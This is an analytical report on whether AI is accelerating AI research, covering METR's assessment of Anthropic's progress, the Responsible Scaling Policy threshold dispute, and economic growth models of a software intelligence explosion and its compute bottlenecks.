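A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this using internal data that Anthropic let METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

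METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses these numbers so that a formula such as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

fits the actual results as closely as possible. Here *s* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model that failed the hard tests with a new one that finds the easy tests trivial.

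METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, not by its public release. If a company used to hold models back for four months and now holds them back for one, release dates would make its progress seem to speed up even if its research had not. Using internal dates also let METR include models that Anthropic never released.

In the main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval only covers uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Nobody can independently measure how much harder one benchmark is than another.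 Recent models have improved more than the index suggests if the newest benchmarks are further apart in difficulty than the analyst assumes, and less if they are closer together.

When METR repeated the analysis with models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look unusually fast. Its other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one.

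Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one can argue from public models alone that capability jumped with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old pace. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was almost six points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above it. METR's data on unreleased models make a jump with no lasting change in the growth rate hard to believe. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. In that case, progress has still accelerated, but by less than the headline figure.

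Most of the METR team concluded, from this and from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Faster progress on such tasks, which software can grade, might not carry over to the judgment that models still lack. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks less useful for measuring the best models.

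### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but METR confidently ruled out faster compute growth as the reason progress had sped up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR could check this obvious rival explanation because it had figures for training compute in each area.

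Nobody can measure the other causes in the same way, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare with. METR had to weigh evidence from the interviews and internal records. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

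METR judges that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. This shift is plausible, since the share of Anthropic's research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI was helping people long before it worked with so little supervision, but it could hardly have had its present effect a year ago.

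The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of progress as a whole. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and the effects of the causes add up, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Cotra is struck by how closely the twelvefold gain in the staff polls matches the tenfold labour speed-up that doubling progress seems to require. The match is less impressive because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's own figure could be much higher or lower. If the real gain is closer to threefold, either AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or it also helps in ways the formula leaves out, such as making better use of research compute. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described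 early signs that this might come soon.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark trend, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80% figure or METR's finding that no shortage of compute or data was holding Anthropic back.

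Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. That is probably true, but it means the best evidence on this question will tend to be secret, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

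How far to trust METR's judgment then depends partly on its independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member declined a job offer that Anthropic made during talks with the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Its staff did not test the unreleased models themselves. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion was wrong, and Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

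### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall capability to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
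2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

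In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

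METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

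Some of this disagreement comes from mixing up two comparisons. The public report compared Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares progress with an earlier rate. If METR's central estimates are right, progress is twice as fast as it was, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore deny that AI has doubled its rate of progress and still meet the policy's first condition. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, which it clearly is.

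Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true number could be above or below the threshold of two. The policy also refers to the *fastest* sustained rate from before, and METR suspects that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Whether or not the true number is above two, Anthropic told the public less than it told METR about how close it was.

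### Pretraining loss as another measure

Benchmarks become uninformative once models pass nearly everything in them. Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after pretraining but before developers train it to follow instructions or use tools. For a text of *N* pieces, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln p(*x*ᵢ | the text before *x*ᵢ).

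If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity, another common way to express this result, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely pieces.

If a company's records showed the loss of its new models falling three times as fast as it used to, that would suggest faster progress in pretraining, but the cause would still be uncertain.

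Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, suggest that progress should slow. They predict that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above some floor. If that fraction were 10%, an excess loss of 1 would fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, with a smaller gain at each step. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain a threefold acceleration. Suppose the earlier fall in loss came entirely from compute growing fourfold a year. For the loss to fall three times as fast, compute would have to grow by a factor of at least 4³, or 64, every year.

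Better algorithms or better data would therefore have to explain much of the fall, unless the figures were misleading. They could be misleading if, for example, the company measured the loss on its own code, because adding similar code to the training data would reduce that loss more than the loss on other text. Even real software progress might not come from AI, because people also find better training methods.

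Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable, including the gains in coding and mathematics from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. So even if the loss fell three times as fast, the company's finished models would not necessarily improve three times as fast.

If limits on AI were based on this measure, a company could make a model look weaker by leaving out training text that resembles the test. It would also have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which adds capability without changing the number.

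### One company and the field

The field sped up before AI did much research. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. People developed that method, so a faster trend across the field is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI. Forecasters who extend the trend may be projecting the effects of one good idea into the future.

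Growth in combined figures can also speed up when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Similarly, a capability trend that tracks the leading company can speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

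Progress on well-specified tasks has very probably accelerated at Anthropic. The best single estimate is that the pace has doubled, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, though outsiders have to rely on METR's account for much of this. METR's figure of 1.4 across all developers is a better guide to the field than its figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, but it doesn't show what caused the acceleration. Other companies may be getting the same help from AI but not publishing the data to show it, or Anthropic may be ahead of them in using its models for research.

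## When feedback outruns diminishing returns

AI progress will keep accelerating by itself only if the help from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas make AI software twice as efficient. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

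Now suppose the work per doubling grows by only half each time, from two papers to three to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, so progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find. In this example, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have an equation that covers both cases. Chan and colleagues write it as

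d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is software quality, *E* is research effort, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast quality is rising. The exponents are easier to interpret after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives growth in proportional terms:

growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

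The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call fishing out. If β is 1, then once software is twice as good, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

For growth to stay at a constant rate, *E*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. That happens when software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and software quality doubles every 8 months, *r* is 1.5. Most estimates of *r* come from comparing past growth rates in this way.

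### What full automation changes

While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. Under full automation it does. If an improvement halves the computation needed to run each AI researcher, the same hardware can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

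growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ−β),

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If *r* is below 1, it slows down.

The step *E* = *kA* is the weakest part of the derivation. It is exact only for improvements that reduce the compute needed to run a model. Many improvements instead let a company train a more capable model on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues assume that these improvements increase effective research effort in the same proportion, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

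Ord points out that a model like this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more.

However, extra AI labour may be worth less than it is in the model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If automated researchers had the same weakness, running twice as many would add little.

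The letter *r* doesn't mean the same thing in all of these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the power of *A* in d*A*/d*t* after full automation. Under either definition, growth accelerates when *r* is above 1, but the values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2 in the sense used here and 1.5 in Ord's.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate if λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. These values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, published in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

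1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long.
3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to double the efficiency of training.
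5. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

If λ is half as large, 0.70, and β is still 1.01, then *r* is about 0.69, and each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if *r* = 1.39 | Months if *r* = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
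| Second | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 25 |
| All nine | 17 | 111 |

After 17 months, software is about 500 times as good in the first case and 8 times as good in the second. Progress in the second case has slowed to about half its initial speed.

The 17-month figure depends on much more than *r*, including how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. If the first doubling took that long, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

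The other reason is that *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Ho and Whitfill say the data are too limited to estimate the exponents separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. They also call a λ above 1 unrealistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another far more than they got in one another's way. So the example is better evidence that acceleration is possible than of how long it would take.

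### The size of the automated workforce

The worked example starts at today's pace, but full automation could also bring a sudden jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from the amount of text that a company's models can produce. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

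10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands.

Chan and colleagues' estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, because the number of tokens per working day could be ten times higher or lower than their central figure. The estimate uses all the computing power that OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers. It also assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models. Forethought questions this because the first such systems may need to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, though later efficiency gains would make them cheaper to run.

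Putting such a workforce into the growth equation gives absurd results. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, effort would rise ten-thousandfold, and progress would become about 400,000 times as fast with λ at 1.40, or 100 times as fast with λ at 0.5. Economists have tested the equation on economies and industries that grow a few percent a year, so we have little reason to trust it for a jump this large. As Ho and Whitfill say, even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

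A large jump in the pace of progress would still matter if *r* were below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, full automation cuts software's doubling time to one month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly to a year of AI progress at the 2025 rate from software and hardware combined. In this example, AI that could already do all AI research would improve a great deal before the slowdown was obvious.

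### Estimates of the returns to research

Ideas do get harder to find in most fields that economists have studied. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research to keep progressing at the same rate. This shows that β is above 0, but *r* could still be above or below 1.

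For technology as a whole, *r* looks low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort normally grows about 4% a year and that a fiftyfold improvement in technology normally takes more than 300 years. Technology then improves about 1.3% a year, which makes *r* roughly one third. For computer hardware, Forethought estimates that *r* has historically been about 7, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be too high, because chips also became cheaper through economies of scale and manufacturing experience. They are also based on total research spending, including equipment, so they don't measure what extra researchers alone would achieve. Even so, *r* differs so much between chips and technology as a whole that other fields are a poor guide to AI software.

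Forethought therefore looks at software, using Epoch AI's estimates. For computer vision, the central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for four other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought thinks these areas are less relevant to frontier AI than computer vision.

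Forethought then adjusts these estimates. They leave out improvements made after the main training run, which might double *r*, and gains in what models can do at all, which might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowers that to about 0.5 to 2 because past software progress happened while researchers were getting more and more hardware, and a loop on fixed hardware would not have that help. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are rough judgments that affect the answer about as much as the data do.

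Ho and Whitfill more recently estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

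Their alternative method, which measures OpenAI's inputs directly from late 2022, gives less support for an explosion. Converted to annual growth, their figures are about 2.3-fold for staff, 3.7-fold for computing power and 3-fold for the efficiency of AI software. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight among inputs because it accounts for about that share of research spending. Combined inputs therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software improved, which implies an *r* just under 1.

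The evidence makes an *r* above 1 quite plausible, but not much more than that. A fixed supply of research compute could lower the effective value of *r*. Ho and Whitfill calculate that it might bring all their estimates below 1, though Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results from two versions of their model.

### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

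Growth in hardware is the main reason to think that the estimates are too high. Some software improvements, such as the Transformer, bring large gains when developers use a lot of computing power for training, but fairly small gains when they use little. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Crediting all of this progress to researchers would overstate what they could achieve with fixed hardware.

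The estimates may also be too low. Most cover only pretraining, so they miss progress in later training and in the programs that turn models into agents. They may also undervalue gains in ability. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, a more capable model could add more to research effort than the equation assumes.

Other errors could raise or lower the estimate of *r*. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language misses some of that work, but counting every paper on computer vision would include a lot of irrelevant research. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research counted. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably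 grown more slowly than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth in inputs and raise the estimate of *r*.

The measure of progress is also flawed. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each area, so they assumed that software had improved at a constant rate, though reasoning models may have sped it up. Existing estimates for AI also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run one. Nobody knows whether *r* is similar for both.

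*r* will also change over time. It must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, so an accurate estimate from past data might not apply when AI research becomes fully automated. Forethought infers that the earlier this happens, the more likely *r* is to be above 1 at that point.

### Measuring the loop before full automation

The condition that *r* is above 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, which they can compare with data from today. They follow an improvement round the loop: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. For each step they use an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the elasticities multiply to more than 1:

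(algorithms' response to research effort) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1.

Here too, *r* is the elasticity of algorithmic progress to research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort is proportional to software quality, so the other two elasticities multiply to 1 and the only remaining condition is that *r* is above 1. While people still do part of the research, better software may increase research effort less than proportionally, and *r* would then need to be higher to compensate.

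Cunningham and colleagues estimate the parts as follows:

- They set *r* at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the supply of computing power.
- They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimate of 6.5 for capability's response to algorithms means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
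- They have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculate how large this effect would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each index point.

Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient and models gain 4.5 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, research effort roughly doubles. When *r* is 1, that is just enough for the next doubling in efficiency to take no longer than the last, which is why 15% is the threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research about 15% more productive.

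The observed figure is about 9% per point. It covers the period from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, to Opus 4.8 in 2026, which scores 16 points higher than Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. Anthropic staff reported the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen increases of 9% multiply to about four.

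The three elasticities multiply to a little under 0.6, so on these numbers the loop was substantial but not self-sustaining. A 1% improvement in software from any other source would lead to a further gain of almost 0.6%, then another of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of more than 2%. METR could therefore be right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, even if progress could not yet keep accelerating without more people or hardware.

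The gap between 9% and 15% is not large compared with the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research effort also includes computing power, so total effort would have risen less than fourfold. Both points suggest the true figure was below 9%.

But the 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think each index point now has a larger effect. In informal emoji polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated the gain at about twelvefold, three times the earlier figure. Taken literally, that threefold increase would meet the 15% threshold unless models had gained more than seven or eight index points in the meantime. The polls are a poor basis for such a calculation, but they show how quickly the answer could change.

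The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that overall software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and if research inputs still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* could be below 1 and the threshold above 15%.

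This calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so AI progress as a whole could accelerate even if software progress on fixed hardware would not. They leave the economic loops out of their estimate partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

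AI companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. The researchers found almost no public data on how much of that spending goes to running AI models.

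## What could hold the loop back

Most of the calculations in the previous section assume that research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. But research also takes computing power, data and time, and some of it may still need people. A shortage of any of these might only reduce the acceleration, or it might cap research effort. If effort were capped, progress would eventually slow down because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

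### Research compute

Researchers find out whether an idea works by training models, so a million automated researchers could end up queueing for the same chips. But researchers with time to spare can also choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

E = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

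E is research effort, K is research compute, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit on fixed compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and effort on fixed compute approaches a ceiling however much labour a company adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Cotra's square-root formula is this case with equal weights on labour and compute.

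The table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't, if both start with equal weight.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even unlimited labour would make research effort only five times as large. If σ were 0.9, there would still be a ceiling, but it would be too high to matter much at first.

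Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from what companies buy. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should buy many more chips per researcher. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

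With total research compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58. This implies that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much research compute per employee. A fixed stock of chips would then not be much of an obstacle, and an explosion would need only an *r* above 1.

However, larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version where the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute used to train its models. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if labour could not replace experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the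 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without AI doing any of the research.

The frontier-experiment result depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the data can't show whether companies run more of them when they become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu admit that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very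 different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The result for total compute isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but not clearly different from it. Allowing for the size of training runs reversed the answer, though it should have made little difference to the estimate if total compute were the right input.

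History gives some reason to doubt that σ is very low for total compute. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Companies still compete hard for both chips and researchers, but under strict complementarity they would have run out of people to use the chips and have little reason to buy more. This objection is weaker against the frontier-experiment version, because the models have grown along with the supply of chips.

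In the middle case, where σ is 1, Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, so *r* must be above 3 for software progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Their central estimates of *r* are all well below that. Even so, multiplying labour by ten thousand would multiply research effort by about 22 before progress began to slow.

The most promising reply is that AI could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size were as informative as a full-sized one, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. But one such improvement raises the pace only once. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

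Better evidence is possible. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents as the researchers. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Progress that comes from larger training runs

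A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, and much apparent progress in algorithms may have come from making those runs larger. According to one 2024 estimate, the training compute that language models needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023 because of better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

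Researchers took a small Transformer, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Removing most of the improvements less than doubled the compute needed. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together gave too high a prediction. It implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

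Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. At a fairly poor level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute. At a better level it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 and combined them with other estimates:

- Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient.
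- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7.
- All the other improvements they included added a factor of 2.6.

Multiplied together, these come to roughly 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, and both depend on scale.

So measured progress can continue without new ideas. Suppose a company trains the same type of modern model every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise about 63% a year, only because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales. Its efficiency relative to a standard Transformer would not rise.

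An automated research team on fixed hardware would miss out on gains of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more chips.

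Scale would also make good ideas harder to recognise. An algorithm that is far better than its rivals in a huge training run may look no better in a small one, or even worse. Researchers would then need large experiments to find it, and the shortage of research compute would limit how many they could run.

The experiments show directly that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to estimate how large it was in 2023. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they extended the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. They also left out progress since 2023, including reasoning models. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that models had improved over the previous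 year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms don't explain well.

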